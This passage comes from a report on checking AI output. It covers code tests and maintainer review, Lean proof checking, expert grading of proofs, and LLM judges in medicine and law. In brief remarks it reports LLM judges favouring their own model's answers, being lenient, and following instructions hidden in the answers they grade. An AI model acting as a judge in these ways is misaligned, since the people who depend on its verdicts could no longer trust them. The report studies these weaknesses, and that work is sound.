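Contributors and auditors also had different incentives. HLE's contributors could win money for questions that models failed, and a question with a subtly wrong official answer could pass that filter as easily as a hard one. Some auditors have an interest in finding faults. FutureHouse develops the kind of research agent that it used in its audit. OpenAI and Alibaba, where Zhai and colleagues work, both build models, and removing or correcting faulty questions may raise those models' scores. Other researchers can check for such bias if auditors publish their evidence for each question. Zhai and colleagues recorded what they changed and why, and Ye and colleagues released the physicians' answers and the raw AI output.

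## Software tests and proof checkers compared with expert review

Software tests and proof checkers normally give the same result every time they run, while expert reviewers are less consistent. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and a proof checker confirms only the exact statement it is given. Experts can look for problems that these checks leave out.

### Maintainers review code that passed its tests

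SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 reported problems, or issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. A model tries to fix each issue, and automated tests determine whether it succeeded. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how 93 developers screened the set, with three checking each issue's description and tests. Epoch estimates that 5–10% of the issues are still faulty.

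In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether code that passes these tests is good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes go into those projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, or "merged". The maintainers knew that some changes came from people, but not which ones.

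The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, which is a false-alarm rate of 32% if all the changes were sound. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many refusals were probably about finishing touches, on which maintainers differ. The projects' standards may also have risen since the changes were originally merged.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human changes. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human change passed the tests. For example, if a model passed the tests on 70% of issues and maintainers accepted its changes on 34%, its adjusted acceptance rate would be 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%, and the gap would fall from 36 points to 20. Across the five models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even so, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half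 of the changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is imprecise because it rests on only 47 human changes. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could mean an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its margins of error. The maintainers may also have recognised human code that was already in their own projects, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. The main result still holds, because the models passed the tests on about 56% of issues on average, and even a 55% baseline would leave a gap of about 18 points between that pass rate and the adjusted score.

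The maintainers had several reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some changes didn't fix the problem, contained bugs or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus satisfied the maintainers barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

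More thorough tests could catch the bugs, which resemble the silent defects that programmers missed in *Looks Fine to Me*. Such tests would do little about code that works today but is hard to maintain, so they are more useful to a team checking whether a program gives the right output than to one that has to maintain the code for years.

Tests can also reject good work. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for one issue (3.7%). METR did not pick these changes at random, and a sample of 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a different set of tasks, found faults far more often.

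The conditions differed from those of real review. The maintainers had no live tests or automatic style checks to run, and knew only that the changes had passed an automated grader. They ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt at each change, while a human contributor usually revises a change after comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models.

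The gap also varied from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, and nobody reviewed the same change twice, so it isn't clear how much of that difference is due to that maintainer's strictness.

### FrontierCode and mergeable code

Asking maintainers to read every change is slow, so Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to write down maintainers' standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task and writing a rubric for it. Some rubric items are "blockers", which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the items it meets.

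Programs check as many of the items as possible:

- Ordinary tests check that the new code works and that the old code still does.
- The grader runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code would not have detected the problem.
- If a valid solution uses an unexpected function name, an LLM adapts the tests to it, so that they don't reject the solution for a superficial reason.
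- An LLM judges readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

Each task's author also tries to make the rubric give a wrong grade, first with a deliberately incomplete solution that might pass and then with a valid but unusual one that might fail.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but has 43% more blockers and larger tasks. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, the model has to fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Grok 4.7 was third at 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in the company's comparison.

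A score of 49.1% combines the blockers with the weighted quality items, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. The blockers can also be a matter of taste. In one task, the model had to write a helper function for warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the change scored zero because the two printing methods might diverge in a later version. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the code and mentioned the problem in a comment.

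METR's human baseline suggests that such differences are common. Lu and colleagues report no equivalent baseline, so we don't know how often a good human contributor would score zero, but it could be fairly often. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because audits found subtle flaws in the merged code.

### What Lean verifies

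A mathematical theorem can be stated completely and exactly, while everything a maintainer wants from a program is hard to write down. Lean is a programming language for writing such mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

Human referees can't offer the certainty of a proof checker for a very long proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Twelve referees for a leading journal spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% sure. Hales then started a project to have a computer check the proof, which took until 2014.

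Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and Lean's reference manual makes that match a condition of trusting a checked proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) finds that most defects in formal benchmarks arise when someone translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example using a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (For real numbers, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its end points.) The faithful version says that a non-empty compact set $K$ contains a point $x$ where $f$ is at least as large as anywhere else in $K$:

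$$\exists x \in K,\ \forall y \in K,\ f(y) \le f(x)$$

One faulty version leaves out "non-empty". It is false because an empty set contains no such point, so nobody could prove it and people would probably notice the mistake. Another swaps the order of the quantifiers, so that for every $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$. This is true of any function, since $x$ can be $y$. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name and that Lean had accepted the proof would think that someone had proved the real theorem.

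The example also shows why checking a statement takes expertise. The sentence in ordinary language omits "non-empty" because mathematicians take it for granted, so the faithful version has to add the condition. In other cases an added condition is a defect. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) audited a textbook's theorems after an AI system had translated and proved them in Lean. Some Lean versions had extra conditions that made them weaker than the textbook's. One textbook theorem covered matrices of any size $n$, but the system had proved seven separate theorems, for $n = 1$ to $7$. The kernel could not catch these defects because it checks only whether each proof is valid.

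AI models can help compare translated statements with the original text, but *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole textbooks, relies on a human expert for the final decision. The models might share the mistakes of the model that wrote the statements, as two reviewers with the same training might. The expert compared every statement used in the textbook tests with the original and found none that needed changing. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many mismatches the expert would have caught.

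### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

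The certification answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the proof appeared:

1. Is the statement right? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Xataka adds that it fits on one line and that Alpöge did not write it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
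3. Does the code prove that statement? The community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages, which makes it very unlikely that a bug in one of them is responsible.

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of them also come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

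People therefore had to judge only one line and the definitions behind it, and programs checked the rest. A 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version should help mathematicians find the main ideas. The mathematician James Maynard points out in TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true.

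Confirming the statement was unusually easy in this case because a vetted version existed before the proof did. It was harder for OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The company announced the proof in September 2026, and community members confirmed it with checkers they had built themselves. But mathematicians still disagreed about whether it answered the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, and more computer checks of the proof could not resolve that disagreement.

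### Mathematicians grade informal proofs

When AI models write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, experts have to judge the argument as well as the statement. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded AI answers to 43 research-level questions, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders.

| What they judged | Pairs who gave the same verdict |
|---|---|
| Overall progress, from 0 to 3 | 56.2% (89.6% within one point) |
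| Whether the final result was correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the answer showed mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| Whether the logic was faulty | 66.7% |

Of the three yes-or-no questions in the table, the graders agreed least about faulty logic, which matters most in a proof. They agreed 66.7% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.33 if they used the two labels at similar rates. Under the one-coin model, which assumes that graders are equally accurate and make independent errors, each would be right about 79% of the time. The benchmark's usual graders may be more accurate, because they know their own questions better than the people who took part in this check. But even 90% accuracy would be far below what mathematicians expect of a published theorem.

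In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges labelled AI proofs as correct or incorrect and could mark a verdict as uncertain, but did so for less than 3% of proofs. Many of those problems were probably easier to judge than research questions, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier one. Together, they suggest that a team shouldn't wait for a grader to express doubt before asking for a second opinion.

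Some projects have two experts grade the same proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) matched 48 experts to university-level problems in the areas where they had published, assigned two to each problem where possible, and had a third settle disagreements. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded more than 40% of the proofs and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point out of seven. Neither procedure would reveal a gap that both graders overlooked. Translating a sample of the approved proofs into Lean could reveal such gaps, although a failed translation might only mean that the proof had skipped a step that is easy to fill in.

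OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics preprints on 6 October 2026. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but worried about errors in the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three preprints the day after the release because a sign error in one also affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to correct a proof and others to correct a hypothesis or a citation. These 17 preprints reflect only the problems people had found by then, so they don't provide an error rate for the whole collection.

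## Language models as judges compared with experts

Compilers and proof checkers can't check whether a diagnosis is sensible or a legal argument is persuasive. The usual automated check for these is an LLM judge, which costs far less than an expert.

### How an LLM judge is set up

A judge's prompt usually contains instructions, a rubric, the answer to be scored and often a reference answer. The judge returns a score, sometimes with a short reason. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges a rubric with 11 criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore an answer's length and phrasing. Each judge had to return 11 scores from 1 to 5 in a machine-readable format.

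Some expert judgment goes into the judge's prompt. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from Swiss law exams. Two of them, who had doctoral-level legal training, repeatedly revised the prompt, mainly to decide how heavily the judge should penalise faults such as invented statutes.

How good a language model judge's agreement with an expert is depends on how often two experts agree with each other. Agreement on 70% of answers is excellent if two experts agree on 67%, but poor if they agree on 95%. GDPval's automated grader, for instance, looked much better when compared with the 71% agreement between experts than with perfect agreement.

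### Physicians' scores on five tasks

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with physicians. Its data set, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Eight general-purpose LLMs scored the same answers using the published rubrics. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on tasks with other scales.

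| Task | Physicians with each other | Best general model | Qwen3-32B before training | After training (PrecepTron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in published case conferences | 92% | 87% | 82% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% | 46% | 61% |
| Treatment and management | 95% | 84% | 72% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 76% | 81% |
| Emergency cases | 88% | 91% | 87% | 91% |

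On three of the five tasks, the best general model reached the physicians' level, but it wasn't the same model each time. By weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, the best general model fell short on four tasks, though by 0.03 or less on three of them.

The comparison also favours the models slightly. Buckley and colleagues compared each physician with another physician, but compared the models with the physicians' agreed or average score, which contains less error. If physicians' errors are independent and equally large, the typical gap between two physicians is 1.41 times one physician's error. The gap between a third, equally good physician and the average of those two is 1.22 times that error. A model could therefore seem to beat the physicians when it was only as good as one of them.

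Adding a fixed correction to the models' scores would not make them match the physicians' scores, because the difference changes direction between types of case. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the case-conference answers an average of 71% of the available points, while the physicians gave them 88%. On emergency cases, Claude gave 82% and the physicians gave 78%.

Buckley and colleagues had more success with training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run itself, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On diagnostic reasoning, the resulting model, PrecepTron, closed 15 points of the 21-point gap between the original model and the physicians after training on 93 scored answers to two cases. On management, it closed only 8 of 23 points. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead did not work as well, and on consultation notes it reduced agreement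 from 76% to 67%.

Training on mostly good answers can teach a judge to give high scores to everything. Buckley and colleagues countered this by repeating the rarer scores in the training data. Without that step, percent agreement on consultation notes fell only from 79% to 77%, but the average kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51, so a team that checked only percent agreement would have missed the problem.

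Even a judge that matched the panel perfectly would repeat the panel's mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-5 received only the opening words of a case, which described a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. It suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders. She had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, caused by an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron still gave the answer 5 out of 5, the score for a list that includes the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues suggest that PrecepTron may have learned this leniency from the physicians.

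The rubric can also be flawed. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on a case of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, although none of its three suggested diagnoses was multiple myeloma. The rubric rewarded well-structured reasoning, so closer agreement between the model judge and the physicians who used the rubric would not have fixed the problem.

### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues tested five language models as judges, none of them trained for the task, on answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The answers were written by five AI models and by local clinicians. Two Rwandan general practitioners scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

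Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Of the individual models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with equivalence on 4 of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. A weighted jury of three models was equivalent on five, but the weights had been chosen to fit the clinicians' scores on these same answers, so the jury might do worse on new ones. A jury that weighted all five models equally was equivalent on only one.

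An LLM judge and a clinician can give similar average scores while criticising different answers. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The clinicians' discussions probably raised their agreement. The judges' agreement shows only that they applied similar standards, as the three LLMs did when they interpreted the Thai bar exam's grading rule the same way.

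The clinicians found some demographic bias in the answers, but virtually all the language-model judges gave every one of roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score on this criterion. A jury that averages five judges' scores can't correct this error when all five give perfect scores.

LLM judges have done much better with narrower criteria. Williams and colleagues note that in OpenAI's own study, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 HealthBench criteria tested, which were specific enough for a yes-or-no verdict. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). These studies differ in other ways besides their rubrics, so they don't prove that narrow criteria caused the improvement. But checking whether an answer states the correct dose requires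 less subjective judgment than rating its "understanding of local context".

Claude, the most expensive model judge in the Rwandan study, cost about 12 cents per answer. A clinician's evaluation cost $9.17, about 75 times as much.

### Lenient judges and strict clinicians

A judge that errs in both directions wastes some expert time, but a consistently lenient one lets bad answers through. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested for leniency by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A safe answer would recognise that information was missing. Four models answered, and four LLM judges decided whether each answer was appropriate.

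Two independent clinicians also judged 50 of the answers, without seeing the verdicts of the four model judges. Clinician O approved 52% and clinician G approved 70%, while the models approved between 66% and 84%. All four models were significantly more lenient than O, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than G. Whether the other three were too lenient therefore depends on which clinician's standard was right.

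The deletions did not always work as intended. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened conversations behind these answers and found that 14 were still answerable. But this doesn't explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between them and the human consensus was larger on clinical questions that really did lack important information.

Agreement among the judges offered only partial protection. All four approved 31 of the answers, of which O rejected eight and G rejected five.

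### Models that judge their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or developer. Researchers have to separate it from general leniency to measure it. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other judges approved an average of 70% of them. But GPT-5.5 was also about 5 points more lenient than the others towards other companies' models, so about 11 points of the 16-point gap remain after accounting for leniency.

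With only 50 answers per model, that gap was not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone, but the association across all four judges was (p = 0.04). The gap could still affect a published comparison. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own answers unsafe, the second-best result. With the other three judges, the figure was 30%, and GPT-5.5 came third.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with a much larger group of experts. It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool. Working blind and in their own specialties, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

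The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the other systems. Ranking four systems on five qualities involves 30 pairwise comparisons. The reported correlations imply that Gemini agreed with the physicians on 22 of these, Claude on 19 and GPT-5.5 on 12, while random guessing would average 15. A jury of all three matched the physicians on 14. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on every quality, but GPT-5.5 rated itself much more highly, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness.

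Not all of these differences are the judges' mistakes. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so their order means little. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. As a judge, GPT-5.5 gave length less weight, which may have been correct. The physicians also worked quickly, spending a median of 127 seconds per submission, and agreed little with one another (kappas of 0.09 to 0.38).

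LLM judges can also favor longer answers. In the Rwandan study, an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.2 for both the clinicians and GPT-5. It multiplied them by 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini, despite an instruction in their prompt to ignore length.

Self-preference also varies between tasks. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic sign of it when three leading models scored one another's answers with detailed clinical rubrics. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found that LLM judgments of French medical answers depended on which system had written the answers. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that recent models preferred their own output to better human work on tasks drawn from Epoch's research. Detailed rubrics may limit self-preference, but a developer can avoid much of the risk by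 not using a model to judge its own output.

People may also favour answers from their own group. The Rwandan clinicians preferred answers by other clinicians more strongly than any model judge tested preferred answers from its own model family. The clinicians' answers may have contained better local advice, but without an independent reference answer, nobody can tell whether that or bias explains the preference.

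### The alternative annotator test

These comparisons don't settle how close to the experts a judge has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no result. It compares how well the LLM and an individual expert each match the other experts:

1. At least three experts and the LLM score the same outputs, preferably 50 to 100 of them.
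2. The researchers set one expert aside. For each output, they check whether the LLM or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. A tie counts for both.
3. They calculate the share of outputs on which the LLM did at least as well as the expert, $\rho_{LLM}$, and the share on which the expert did at least as well as the LLM, $\rho_{expert}$.
4. They test whether the LLM's share is significantly above the expert's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$, for the LLM's lower cost:

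$$\rho_{LLM} > \rho_{expert} - \varepsilon$$

5. They repeat this for every expert and correct for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

The recommended allowance is 0.1 when the LLM would replace crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts' time costs more. An LLM can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it would replace. Suppose an LLM is compared with each of three experts on 100 answers, and each time the LLM is closer on 30, the expert is closer on 33 and they tie on 37. Counting ties for both, the LLM gets 67% and the expert 70%, so the LLM passes with an allowance of 0.2. The allowance is largest for expert work, where a wrong verdict may also do the most harm, so a hospital might reasonably set it to zero.

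The test doesn't check verdicts against an outside reference answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the experts' majority verdict, or their mean for numerical scores. If five general practitioners all approved the low meropenem dose from the first section, a judge that correctly rejected it would lose to them.

Results depend heavily on the task. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, and at least one passed on nine of ten data sets. In describing skin lesions, the models passed on features of colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to data in which different people rated different items. It replaces one human rating in each panel with the LLM's and tests whether agreement within the panel gets worse. LLMs passed in about half of the experiments on real data.

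### Swiss, German and Polish law exams

Fan and colleagues applied the alternative annotator test to 50 AI answers to law exam questions. Three legal experts scored the answers from 0 to 10 and differed by an average of 1.95 points. The LLM judge used the lowest score from three models, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, to reduce the effect of a model that scores its own answers too highly.

The group passed against all three experts with no allowance. With each expert excluded in turn, the group was closer than that expert to the other two on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers (68% to 74%). A judge exactly as accurate as the experts would win half of these comparisons. If the experts' errors were independent and similar in size, a judge that always gave the true score would win only about 70%, because the average of the other two experts is imprecise.

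The group therefore did about as well as a perfect judge would. But a judge that shared the experts' habits could get the same result, and with 50 answers, the group's true win rate could be more than ten points lower. Fan and colleagues also chose this group after comparing several judges with these experts, which may make its result look slightly better than it is.

The result was weaker in BenGER, the German benchmark. Nagl and colleagues had five reviewers grade 45 case solutions, with three blind reviews of each. The main LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points on a 100-point scale with a pass mark of 50. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the typical error is about 14 points for one reviewer and 11 for the judge, based on that difference and the reviewers' average spread of 23.9 points. The judge would then be somewhat more accurate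 than a single reviewer, but still unreliable near the pass mark.

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the alternative annotator test on solutions written by people, some with AI help, by winning against three of the five reviewers. The other four judges failed. With so few reviews per person, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 15% to 95%.

On AI-written solutions, which matter most for checking AI output, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate fell from 60% to zero, and the other judges' rates also dropped. But there were only 15 such solutions, or about nine per reviewer, so even a good judge would have had little chance of a statistically significant win. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64, which suggests that AI-written work may be harder for it to grade.

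*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. LLM judges often reached different verdicts from the official examining committee. Problems with the models' work included invented material, wrong citations and weak arguments.

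The study covered one exam and three models, so it is weak evidence of how often LLM judges would be wrong elsewhere. But the committee applied the same standard that decides whether a person may sit in the chamber, so its disagreement with the LLM judges is hard to dismiss as noise. Karp and colleagues also point out that legal work has to be right every time, not just on average. An LLM judge that passes the alternative annotator test can still approve an invented citation.

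### Grades that come with reasons

A candidate who fails an exam is entitled to know why. Nagl therefore argues that a grading method must apply a stated standard and justify the result, and that agreement with human graders is not enough. The survey proposes that experts write a rubric for each task and that the judge give a verdict on every criterion, quoting the answer, so that an examiner could check each step.

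In a study Nagl cites, attorneys ranked answers of three quality levels more accurately by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them with a rubric. The argument for rubrics is that they let someone find and correct a mistake. A pairwise preference shows a lawyer which of two contract analyses is better, but not which clause the worse one misread.

A judge's quotation can give false reassurance, because it identifies a passage without showing that the passage meets the criterion. Nagl also finds that researchers have not tested how LLM judges in law grade sound arguments that depart from the model answer, or whether they penalise one early mistake again in every later step. Researchers also have not tested whether examiners correct a judge that is confidently wrong. LLM judges can also follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading.

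The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a score counts as an automated decision if someone else's decision draws strongly on it. An examiner who simply adopts an LLM judge's grade may therefore turn it into a solely automated decision, which data protection law restricts. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using LLM judges for practice feedback, for benchmarks and as assistants to examiners, but not as replacements for examiners when a grade counts.

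### Screening answers or replacing the reviewer

An LLM judge could approve answers on its own, or screen them and send doubtful ones to an expert. Afrasyab's 50 answers allow a rough comparison. The table shows how many answers each check would have flagged, first with O's verdicts as the reference and then with G's.

| Check | Caught, of 24 that O rejected | Wrongly flagged, of 26 that O accepted | Caught, of 15 that G rejected | Wrongly flagged, of 35 that G accepted |
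|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| At least three of four judges must approve | 12 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| All four judges must approve | 16 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| The other clinician | 13 | 2 | 13 | 11 |

Replacing O with GPT-5.5 would let through 17 of the 24 answers that O considered unsafe. If O instead read only the answers that the four judges did not all approve, O would read 19 of the 50 answers and stop 16 of the 24, but would not see the other eight. G would have stopped fewer of the 24 by reading all 50.

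At the prices in the Rwandan study, using four judges at 12 cents each and having a clinician review 38% of the answers would cost about $4 per answer, compared with $9.17 for having a clinician review every answer. The catch rate is less certain than the saving, because the sample is small and the unanimity rule was one of eight that Afrasyab compared on the same answers. The rule's advantage may therefore shrink on new answers.

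Using AI judges to screen answers also carries a risk that using AI critics to help human reviewers does not, because the judges' scores determine which answers no person will read. If every judge misses demographic bias, no answer will be sent to the expert for that reason. An expert therefore has to check a random sample of the approved answers, preferably before seeing the judges' scores, as is also necessary when two human reviewers share mistakes.

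Replacing experts entirely with model judges is easier to defend when the systems being compared differ widely. Using PrecepTron, Buckley and colleagues reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human scores. In BenGER, 12 systems had average scores ranging from 38 to 69 out of 100, and five other judges' rankings of them correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with the main judge's ranking. Those correlations do not show that the rankings are right. When Feng and colleagues compared four strong systems, a jury of three models did no better than chance at reproducing the physicians' ranking.

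## Rating and review in working practice

Few organisations publish tests of their own reviewers. Most of what outsiders know about everyday rating and review comes from leaked instructions, workers' accounts, regulators' agreements and court orders.

### Instructions to the people who rate Gemini

In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported a change in the internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rate answers by Google's Gemini. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors were previously supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field.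 They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

The wording is fairly well documented, because TechCrunch saw the text and Google defended the new version. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. It is only a suspicion that the change made Gemini less accurate. Testing this would require comparing ratings or answers from before and after the change, and neither Google nor TechCrunch published such a comparison.

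Google's defence works for style and format, which a non-specialist can judge, but less well for correctness. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that most raters share, such as lay readers' preference for confident medical answers. A new version of Gemini whose cardiology answers were more fluent but just as wrong as the old version's could score higher.

Skipping also has a drawback. One contractor said they had thought the point of skipping was to give the task to "someone better", but that only happens if the pool includes a cardiologist. Otherwise the hardest prompts go unrated. The effect of the new rule therefore depends largely on what Google does with the notes. If its analysts set aside correctness ratings from people who say they don't know the field, the rule does little harm and Google still gets their opinions on layout. In the reply Engadget reports, Google doesn't say whether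 they do this.

### Time, training and tired experts

SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* relays other complaints that AI workers made in interviews with the Guardian: vague instructions, minimal training, unrealistic time limits and medical answers they weren't qualified to assess. SlashGear's writer, who had done similar work for several outsourcing companies, also found the time too short and never learned whose model the ratings were for.

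These are allegations, though they come from people with direct experience and fit the Gemini guidance. Workers who now warn their families about AI may not be typical of raters, and their accounts can't show how many wrong answers raters missed because of the deadlines.

Developers also recruit professionals, as OpenAI did for HealthBench and GDPval. But a professional in a hurry may not use much of their expertise. Review times range from over an hour per comparison in GDPval to about two minutes per submission in Feng and colleagues' study of medical AI tools.

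Even a team that wants expert ratings may struggle to get enough of them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is based on a study in which one researcher joined a university team for 12 weeks in 2025 and recorded about 71 hours of observations. Three people were developing a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, and the experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre.

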